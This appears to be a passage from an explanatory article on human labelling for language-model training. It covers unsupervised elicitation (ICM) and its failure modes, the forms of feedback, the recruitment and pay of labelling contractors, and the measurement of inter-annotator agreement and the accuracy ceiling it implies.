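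There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Pick about eight claims, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that are logically connected to labelled ones get about a hundred times the usual weight.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the others.
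4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Compute $\Delta$, the change in $U$. Keep the new labels if $\Delta$ is positive, and otherwise keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. With the published settings, ICM keeps a change that lowers the score by 2 about 82% of the time at the first step, but only about 21% of the time at the thousandth. Keeping some of these changes lets the search escape from a bad start, and it can also revise any early label. The search takes two to four steps per claim on average. Developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

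Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The probabilities below are invented.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label given the other three | Contradictions counted | Score with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
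| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| All true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The top row has the best score of the three consistent labellings. The labelling in the row below is just as consistent, and scores lower only because the base model associates harmlessness with honesty and working code. Labelling everything true scores even better than the top row, because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is too small here to outweigh that. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice, so ICM repairs contradictions at every step instead of relying on the penalty.

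### How well the self-labelled models did

The main tests used Llama 3 base models. The 8-billion-parameter model judged whether a solution to a GSM8K maths problem was correct. The 70-billion-parameter model judged whether an answer from TruthfulQA was true, which of two answers from the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on different labels.

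| Task | Reference labels | With reference labels | With ICM labels | With GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | One crowdworker's choice per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | Bloggers' own statements | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on correct answers (often called golden labels), while simple prompting of the same base models did little better than guessing. The researchers found this suspiciously good, so they reran the method on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the result on a different base model with separate code. An older method that uses logical consistency but not mutual predictability reached only 67% on GSM8K and 63% on TruthfulQA, so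 mutual predictability seems to be the main reason ICM performs well.

Namjoo and colleagues showed that many of the true answers in TruthfulQA can be identified from surface features such as negation, so the score on that test should be read with some caution. Such a pattern also makes labels easy to predict from one another, which may have helped ICM.

On Alpaca, the training labels came from one person per pair, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority vote slightly better than a model trained on single judgements did. This is useful to anyone planning to buy one cheap label per item, but it is little evidence about labels from trained and supervised labellers.

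The blog posts are a clearer case of a model outperforming its labellers. Five annotators hired through Upwork, all native speakers, averaged 60% accuracy on the test posts, while ICM reached about 80%. The base model had learned regularities in men's and women's writing that people do not notice. Human labels would have hidden this ability, but scoring the test still required the bloggers' own statements of their gender.

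For their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They labelled 5,000 pairs of answers with a variant of ICM suited to long texts and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels as good as those Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

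Tests of the reward models themselves show more clearly when human labels are worth buying. Training on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat training on 512 human labels, by 6% on average with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the number of human labels was raised to 5,000, Haiku still did slightly better when trained on ICM's labels, but Sonnet did better when trained on the human ones. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so good human labels added something there that the base model could not supply.

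People still contributed to every one of these runs. They wrote the description of each task, which for the assistant was "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They also chose the prompts and the rule for spotting contradictions, and supplied the answers used for testing. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the finding that they were equally good depends on the judgements that went into that model. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles an assistant should follow and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

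### A preference that the text cannot reveal

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one contains the word "sun", and the researchers labelled that poem as better. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

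The base model already has the ability it needs here, since it can easily find the word "sun". The information it lacks is small. The instruction "prefer poems that mention the sun" is 33 characters long, or 264 bits in a plain text file, much less than the shortest programs that helped with school mathematics. But those bits describe one person's taste, and the model cannot discover them by making its own judgements coherent. Human labels supply choices of this kind. Ten labelled pairs would already be strong evidence, because a preference unrelated to the sun would favour the sun poem in all ten only about once in a thousand times.

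Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach the same boundary through theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, which analyses a family of methods that includes close relatives of ICM. They conclude that the supervision comes from pretraining, so the methods should work when the base model approximates the source of the right answers well. Their guarantee is only a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases, and they have not tested it against rival methods.

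In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and French fries. The other 70% never use it and split equally among four other combinations of sauces, with 17.5% choosing each. The most coherent pair of answers is then mayonnaise on both, although most people want it on neither. When people hold different views, maximising coherence can select the view of the largest consistent minority, and the method doesn't check whether that is fair.

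Qiu and colleagues also found that the search can go on too long. They ran their own version on a 1-billion-parameter model for 40 rounds, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on average. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, though picking the best of 40 rounds inflates that figure. They recommend stopping early, but a developer needs some way to measure accuracy during the search to do that.

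### When the most coherent answer is the wrong one

In the sun experiment, the researchers knew that the method had failed because they had written the correct answers themselves. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (February 2026) argue in a reply, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that standard benchmarks hide such failures. They built datasets with three difficulties that are likely to arise in real work, and used them to test methods that rely on either no labels or only labels from a much easier task.

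The first difficulty is that something other than truth may stand out more to the model. The researchers took pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, whereas extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A developer who used these methods without an answer key would get consistent labels for the wrong concept.

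Real data is also often lopsided. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for ranking safe and malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from the lopsided data scored above 0.75. Training on an easy labelled task instead gave 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

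Finally, some questions have no answer for the model to find. The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. For every method tested without full labels, the mathematics contributed less than 60% of the variation, so the methods were about as confident about politics as about mathematics and treated differences of opinion as matters of fact.

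Combining several methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. The study does not overturn the results for ICM, because it tested no method that fine-tunes the model and replaced ICM's search with a less compute-intensive procedure. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the data was artificial. Their warning about silent failure still applies to fine-tuned models, since a developer with no labels cannot tell if the model has learned the wrong concept.

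### Which behaviours need labels

A developer can decide which behaviours need human input by imagining two customers who have the same base model and the same documents but want different things. If the right answer would be the same for both, the behaviour depends on a fact or a skill, and the model may already have learned it in pretraining. If the right answer would differ, somebody has to tell the model which one to give. A preference that can be stated in a sentence can go into the instructions. People need to label examples when they recognise what they want but cannot state it fully, or when several written preferences conflict.

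Suppose a developer is building an assistant that helps tenants write to their landlords. The layout of a formal letter is the same for everyone, and a prompt or a few dozen demonstrations should get the model to produce it. Whether a letter describes the law correctly is also a matter of fact. After checking that the base model knows the relevant law, the developer can try ICM, automatic tests or AI feedback, and can pay lawyers to label a test set instead of the whole training set. How firm the letter should sound is a choice, so the developer needs comparisons from tenants, or from people who know what tenants want. When the assistant should stop and recommend a lawyer is also a choice. A written rule can cover the clear cases, and labels can settle the borderline ones.

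The test set needs human labels even when the training set does not, and it should include the cases that would do the most harm. If 1% of letters contain a dangerous legal error, a random sample of 500 will include only about five of them, so the developer should look for such letters deliberately. The developer should also test kinds of letter that the training data did not cover, since Laubrock's correctly labelled news texts made the answers worse on chat messages.

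## Choosing what to ask labellers and whom to ask

The developer of the tenants' assistant has worked out which questions only people can settle, such as how firm a letter should sound, but still has to decide what to ask labellers to do. A labeller could write a model letter, choose between two letters, score one, correct it, comment on its faults, or list what any good letter must contain. These tasks differ in how long they take, what the model learns from them and how they go wrong.

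### Six forms of label

| Form | What the labeller supplies | What training can use | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete answer | One text to imitate | The labeller's own skill limits it |
| Comparison | A choice between two answers | Which answer should score higher | Both answers may be bad, and the choice shows neither why one won nor by how much |
| Rating | A score for one answer, such as 1 to 7 | A level of quality | People use the scale differently and give many answers the same score |
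| Correction | An edited version of the model's answer | A better text, paired with the original | Light edits leave a badly planned answer badly planned |
| Critique | Comments on an answer's faults | Reasons, once a person or model turns them into changes | Vague comments are hard to turn into a reward |
| Rubric item | One requirement for a good answer | A check that applies to every answer to that prompt | An answer can meet every listed requirement and fail in an unlisted way |

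A choice among $m$ possible labels carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits of information, which gives a rough way to compare the forms. A comparison carries up to 1 bit and a rating from 1 to 7 up to 2.8. Ranking $K$ answers carries up to $\log_2 K!$ bits, which is 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine therefore hold only about half as much information as 36 separate ones could, which helps to explain the overfitting in InstructGPT's reward model. A labeller who ticks ten yes-or-no rubric items supplies up to 10 bits about a single answer and also shows what was wrong with it.

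Developers can get more out of a comparison by asking for one extra click or edit. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, audited the public documents on six families of models and found several examples. For Llama 2, Meta's labellers also stated how much better the chosen answer was, on a scale of four levels. Meta turned this into a margin $m$ in the reward model's loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

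Without a margin, a gap of 1 between the two scores gives a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 1, the same gap gives a loss of 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In 2022, Anthropic also collected the strength of each preference, but used it only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. For Llama 3, Meta let labellers improve the answer they had chosen. The edited answer ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one, so one task yields three comparisons.

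### Why judging is often easier than writing

Many people can tell which of two letters they would rather send, even if they could have written neither, because recognising a good answer is easier than finding one among all possible texts. Judging also lets people teach a model things they could not have demonstrated. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who trains medical chatbots, told CNN that the model sometimes gives answers she wouldn't have thought of (Gold, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, February 2026). She can approve such an answer even though she would never have demonstrated it.

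The advantage disappears when checking an answer takes as much work as producing it. A tenant can judge a letter's tone in a minute but cannot tell whether the statute it cites exists, while a lawyer can find out by looking it up. If nobody looks it up, labellers will probably prefer the more confident letter. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) warn that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers and lose finer differences that ratings preserve. They recommend collecting several forms of feedback together. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments, including one in which reward models trained on mixed feedback outperformed those trained on a single form.

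### When ratings and comparisons conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the form of the question changes the result. They collected two kinds of label for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model: a rating from 1 to 7 for each answer, and a direct choice between two answers, with "equal" allowed. They then converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 and a 4 counted as a vote for the first answer, and compared these preferences with the direct choices.

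On 500 pairs labelled by people, the two forms gave different results 59.4% of the time. Most of these conflicts were mild, with one form producing a tie and the other a winner in about 45% of all pairs. In another 14.2%, the two forms picked opposite winners, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Some of these conflicts would have happened without any change of form, because people often disagree about such pairs. When a fourth person compared answers that three others had already compared, their choice matched the majority's only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

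The conflicting pairs also tended to be closer in quality, so the choice of question could more easily change which answer came out ahead. In one case, the labellers who compared two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down for being dense and for not following the task.

The form of the label also affected which model did better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to a prompt. The training labels came from GPT-3.5, because human labels were too expensive at that scale. Human judges then assessed the chosen answers to 553 new instructions against answers from OpenAI's DaVinci003.

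| Alpaca's answer | Win rate when judges compared answers | Gain over Alpaca alone, comparing | Gain over Alpaca alone, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 33.9% | – | – |
| Picked by the ratings reward model | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Picked by the comparisons reward model | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The ratings model's lead in the last column is too small to mean much, since a win rate on 553 instructions has a margin of error of about 4 points. More importantly, the comparisons model's lead of nearly 6 points disappeared when the judges rated answers instead of comparing them. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the judge. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement, and should also collect ratings on part of the test set.

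### Instructions set the target

Which answers labellers prefer depends on their instructions, and OpenAI used two sets for InstructGPT. When labelling the training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were "what we really care about". They had not done so in training because it required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. One open problem was how to teach the model to refuse some requests without also refusing innocent ones.

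Under the evaluation rules in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers should normally rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not a high-stakes one such as giving medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but have different faults, labellers should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user.

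Suppose a tenant asks for a letter disputing a deduction from their deposit. Letter A is persuasive and ready to send, but gets a legal deadline slightly wrong. Letter B is vaguer but contains no errors. A labeller told to put helpfulness first picks A, but under the evaluation rules the same labeller picks B, because the letter involves legal advice. Both choices follow the instructions. A reward model trained on choices of the first kind will learn to score A higher, and collecting more labels under the same instructions will only reinforce this.

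In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic avoided ranking the two criteria. According to Chalkidis, it collected labels for each separately and balanced the two sets afterwards. It mostly let crowdworkers interpret the criteria "as they see fit", hoping for a diversity of views. In the harmlessness task, labellers tried to provoke the model into misbehaving and then chose the more harmful of its two answers. Combining the raw labels from both tasks without reversing the harmlessness choices would therefore have rewarded harmful answers.

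Labellers can answer a good question from the text alone. OpenAI at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because they had to speculate about how somebody might use the answer. It asked instead whether the answer contained violent or sexual content, denigrated a protected group, or was unsuitable for a customer assistant.

Even careful instructions will miss some cases. OpenAI's researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room and rewrote passages of the instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. A developer who revises instructions this way should record which version each label followed, so they can later separate or redo the labels that follow an abandoned rule.

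Labellers also need a way to decline to choose. Without one, they have to pick an answer even when they have no preference, and their choice looks like a real preference in the data. Contractors marked about 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data as ambiguous, and OpenAI let them skip very unclear tasks and mark similar answers as tied. Users will keep sending unclear prompts, so the developer should ask labellers why they skipped a prompt instead of just deleting it. If the prompt was unclear, a labeller can write a demonstration in which the assistant asks what the user meant, and an expert can judge prompts that the labeller knew too little about.

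### Screening labellers and settling disputes

OpenAI selected its contractors by having candidates flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to delicate prompts, and state which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. It looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers' labels on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but treated both as soft cutoffs. Meta tested the people who wrote Llama 2's demonstrations on grammar, reading comprehension and their understanding of the guidelines. Anthropic mainly picked the most prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality.

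Selecting people who agree with the researchers removes careless candidates, but it also removes careful ones who hold different views, and it cannot detect mistakes that the researchers also make. It therefore works best on items with a checkable answer. For questions of taste, Xu and colleagues recommend treating recruitment like a survey. The developer defines the population the model will serve, sets quotas for groups within it, recruits through several channels and records labellers' backgrounds. If a group makes up 50% of the users but only 20% of the labellers, the developer can then weight its labels to count for 50% of the total.

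New labellers should start with practice items that come with explained answers. The developer can then mix hidden test items with known answers into the normal work. Suppose a labeller must get at least 8 out of 10 two-option test items right to pass. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, someone who is right 75% of the time passes 53% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. Ten items are enough to catch most people who click at random, but not to separate a mediocre labeller from a good one, so the developer should keep adding test items.

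Collecting several labels per item multiplies the cost, so a developer can save money by doing it only for the test set and a random sample of the training set. The developer also needs a rule for disagreements. For their reference labels, Bansal and colleagues took the majority of three people's comparisons and chose at random when all three differed. This rule is acceptable for research on averages, but disagreements about a letter that might lead to someone losing their home should go to adjudication, in which a more experienced person reads the item and the labellers' reasons and then decides.

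The adjudicator should record whether the disagreement came from a slip, an unclear instruction or a difference of view, because only a slip justifies discarding the overruled label. Xu and colleagues urge developers to keep and publish every individual label. They cite HelpSteer2, a public dataset whose creators first released only average scores and later added the individual annotations.

### Who labels in 2026

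InstructGPT needed about 40 contractors. AI companies now buy much of their labelling through brokers such as Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake, which recruit general workers and specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, put the market at $17 billion or more, but Gold, who reports the estimate, doesn't explain how it was made. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold in February 2026 that the company was paying out over $1 million a day. By August the company said it was paying more than $4 million a day across 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

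Mercor says its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Generalists who check AI search results get $50, and psychiatry experts get up to $350. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports rates of up to $150 for poets and $250 for dermatologists, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 for civil rights attorneys. If Mercor's figures are right, though, its contractors earn only about $930 a week each, which is roughly nine hours of work at the average rate.

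Much of this work now consists of writing rubrics, which people or AI judges can then apply. Katya, a former journalist, describes one project in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. At Mercor's average rate, a three-hour task would cost $315 in pay alone.

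Projects may also split the work between teams. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*, Tasha Kozak, a school social worker, says she is on a team of 40 that writes prompts about fictional cases, while another team reviews the model's answers. This division is efficient, but the person who knows what a prompt was meant to test may never see the answer.

Expertise helps less when experts disagree about what is good. Foody told Gold that Mercor had hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. But people find different things funny, so he concluded that the project needed experts on the humour of different places.

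Users supply labels too, when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. They know what they meant by their prompt, whereas a contractor has to guess. But Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a developer cannot control users' prompts or make users repeat a judgement, which rules out hidden test items and consistency checks. Users also have little incentive to choose carefully. Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is the better one. In its simplest form, their method assumes that a user picks A's answer with probability

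$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where $\mu$ is how often fully attentive users prefer A, and $\eta$ is this user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicks to 1 for full attention. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.7. Over 20 comparisons, an attentive user picks A 14 times on average and a random clicker 10 times. Keeping only the users who picked A at least 14 times would retain about 61% of the attentive users and 6% of the random clickers. Cai and Li use a more refined statistical estimate of each user's attentiveness, and report that filtering the data this way improved the resulting models.

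Clicks alone are not enough to estimate both $\eta$ and $\mu$. A fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ and a user with $\eta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$ both pick A 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$ separately. A more serious weakness is that a careful user who prefers B's style looks inattentive, so the filter can remove real disagreement.

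### Deadlines, pay rules and borrowed answers

Workers' accounts give reasons to worry about the quality of paid labels, but they don't measure it. A communications specialist whom the Turkish news site Bianet calls Victoria said her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers earned nothing for tasks that ran over. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks, while the project's workforce tripled. Team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing rubrics. Another worker, Katya, said Mercor offered her a second project on a Sunday evening, that training began 45 minutes after she signed, and that she worked until she had to sleep.

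Under rules like Victoria's, a lawyer who stops to check a citation risks losing the pay for the whole task. That risk probably makes the labels worse, but neither account includes accuracy figures or a comparison with people who had more time, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A developer can measure how a time limit affects accuracy on their own project by randomly assigning labellers a short or a long limit and comparing their accuracy on hidden test items. They need about 700 test answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, and more if a few labellers supply most of the answers. The same design can compare payment per task with payment per hour.

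Labellers can also save time by asking a chatbot. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some doing so, but the article gives no figure. The practice turns a human label into AI feedback without the developer's knowledge. If several labellers use the same chatbot, they share its mistakes, and their close agreement may look like a sign of quality.

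Checking each labeller against the majority might not expose someone who submits a language model's answers. On the 500 comparisons that Bansal and colleagues used to measure agreement, GPT-3.5 matched the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, almost as often as a fourth person did. But it used the answer options differently from people. It called 47% of pairs equal across the full dataset, while people called 31% equal in a smaller sample, and it gave the top rating to fewer than 5% of answers, much less often than people did. Newer models may differ from people in other ways, or not detectably.

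Secret chatbot use by labellers also wastes money, because a developer who is content with a chatbot's judgement can buy it directly for far less. Bansal and colleagues paid about $600 for 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5, or 1.3 cents each. A person on $50 an hour who spends five minutes on a comparison costs about $4.17, roughly 300 times as much.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can learn little about the people who labelled a model's training data. Chalkidis searched the public documents on models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba up to August 2025 for answers to ten questions, and found most of the answers in the early papers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI described how it screened its contractors and published a survey of their backgrounds, which 19 people answered. Chalkidis found no further information about labellers in OpenAI's documents on GPT-4 and later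 models. Meta described its screening for Llama 2 but not for later versions, and Google and Alibaba do not explain how they chose labellers in their documents on Gemma and Qwen.

The system cards, which developers publish to describe a model and its safety tests, contain only general statements. In its Claude 3 card, Anthropic says it uses several data work platforms, which hire and manage workers who choose preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against criteria and probe the model for safety weaknesses. The Claude 4 card has a similar passage. Chalkidis found no figure for how much human preference data went into either model. In its report on the first Gemini model, Google says it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but does not make clear whether these included preference labels.

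Xu and colleagues write that major developers almost stopped reporting on labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022, although Meta described its Llama 2 screening in 2023. Workers cannot easily provide this information themselves. CBS News found that they must sign non-disclosure agreements and that job postings rarely name the AI developer. Katya's managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

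A company that buys labels is in a better position because it can make disclosure a condition of the contract. It can ask the supplier for the number of labellers and their qualifications, every version of the instructions, time limits and pay rules, results on hidden test items, and the policy on using AI tools.

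## Measuring agreement and working out the ceiling it sets

Hidden test items measure accuracy only on questions whose answers the developer already knows. Most labels concern other questions, such as which of two letters a tenant would rather send. For those, the usual evidence of quality is how often labellers agree. Many researchers also treat the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model can reach. For InstructGPT, that estimate could be off by as much as 11 percentage points.

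### Three measures of agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items that two labellers give the same label. Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 letters drafted by the tenants' assistant and mark each acceptable or not.

| | Lawyer 2: acceptable | Lawyer 2: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1: acceptable | 80 | 8 |
| Lawyer 1: not acceptable | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 84 letters, which sounds good. But each of them accepted 88 letters, and two people who accepted 88% of letters at random, without reading any, would agree on about 79%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

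$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.7888}{1 - 0.7888} \approx 0.24$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, in this case $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the lawyers had agreed on 84 letters but each had accepted only half of all the letters, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68.

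The plain agreement rate can be almost meaningless when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations, with criteria written by physicians for marking a model's answers. Two physicians independently reviewed each adapted criterion, and their verdicts matched on 93.7% of them. But both had approved 93.6% of the criteria, so they almost never raised the same objection to a criterion. Each may well have missed most of the faults that the other found.

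Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of labellers, with missing labels and with rating scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. With yes-or-no verdicts, every mismatch counts as 1, and alpha is close to kappa (0.25 for the two lawyers). With ratings, researchers usually square the difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

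The choice matters for ratings because raters often differ by just one point. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer, after half an hour of training. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time and were two or more points apart about 17% of the time. The researchers counted one-point differences as agreement and dropped the items with larger ones. The remaining items are easier than the original set, so a model's results on them will probably look too good.

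### Published agreement rates

When labellers choose between two answers shown in random order, they agree by chance about 50% of the time, so kappa is about $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives an agreement rate of 72.6 ± 1.5% for the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data and 77.3 ± 1.3% for held-out contractors, who had not taken the screening test. People can evidently agree this often without screening, but the two groups may have judged different answers, so the comparison doesn't show that screening failed.

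OpenAI's earlier work on summaries found similar rates. Its researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts the agreement between labellers and researchers at 77 ± 2%. Agreement varied widely around these averages. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also makes the labels depend on one another, so a developer cannot use the 95% to estimate how accurate each person is alone.

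Choosing among more options lowers the agreement rate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of several texts and matched the researchers' choice 44 ± 5% of the time for sentiment and 38 ± 5% for summaries. With four texts, for example, chance agreement would be 25%, so 44% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.25.

Experts don't agree much more often than contractors. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Nearly all of the 29,511 cases had exactly two verdicts, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. In the Japanese study, the physicians who graded model answers agreed on 75.6% of 911 items.

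| Labels | Whose labels | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | Training labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT comparisons | Held-out labellers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Comparisons of summaries | Researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Comparisons of summaries | Labellers and researchers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| HealthBench verdicts | Physicians | about 77.5% | 65% | about 0.36 |
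| JHealthBench-L verdicts | Physicians | 75.6% | 50% | 0.51 |

Hisada and colleagues published the last kappa, and the others were calculated from the rates. The two medical datasets have similar agreement rates but very different kappas, because physicians judged that 77% of the HealthBench criteria were met, while the Japanese verdicts must have split almost evenly. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as the labellers, so a buyer should not use it to rank teams that worked on different material.

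Replacing individual physicians would have done little to reduce disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and that removing the votes of seven outlying physicians cut the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Missing information had a larger effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases whose prompts lacked context or were ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases without such problems. When only the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. Even so, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

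Changing the task can also raise agreement. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual agreement rate for preference labels at 60–75%. In an experiment on 200 pairs of texts, labellers agreed more often on which text was better if they first scored five qualities, including readability and logic. They may have read more carefully, or merely started weighing the same five qualities.

### From an agreement rate to a ceiling

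Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

For $a = 0.726$ this gives $p = 0.836$. A model that always picked the right answer would match a labeller's choice 83.6% of the time, although another labeller matches it only 72.6% of the time. The model does better because it adds no random errors of its own.

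Real items vary in difficulty. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a labeller picks the more popular answer to item $i$, which is at least one half. A model that always predicts the popular answer has the best possible accuracy $c$ at predicting a single label:

$$c = \mathbb{E}[p_i], \qquad a = \mathbb{E}\big[p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\big]$$

For any $p_i$ between one half and 1, $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$ is at most $p_i$, so $c$ cannot be lower than $a$. The same expression is a convex function of $p_i$, so its average is at least $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, and this limits $c$ from above:

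$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For InstructGPT's training labellers, the ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 83.6% if all comparisons are equally hard, and 72.6% if labellers all agree on about 45% of the comparisons and choose at random on the other 55%.

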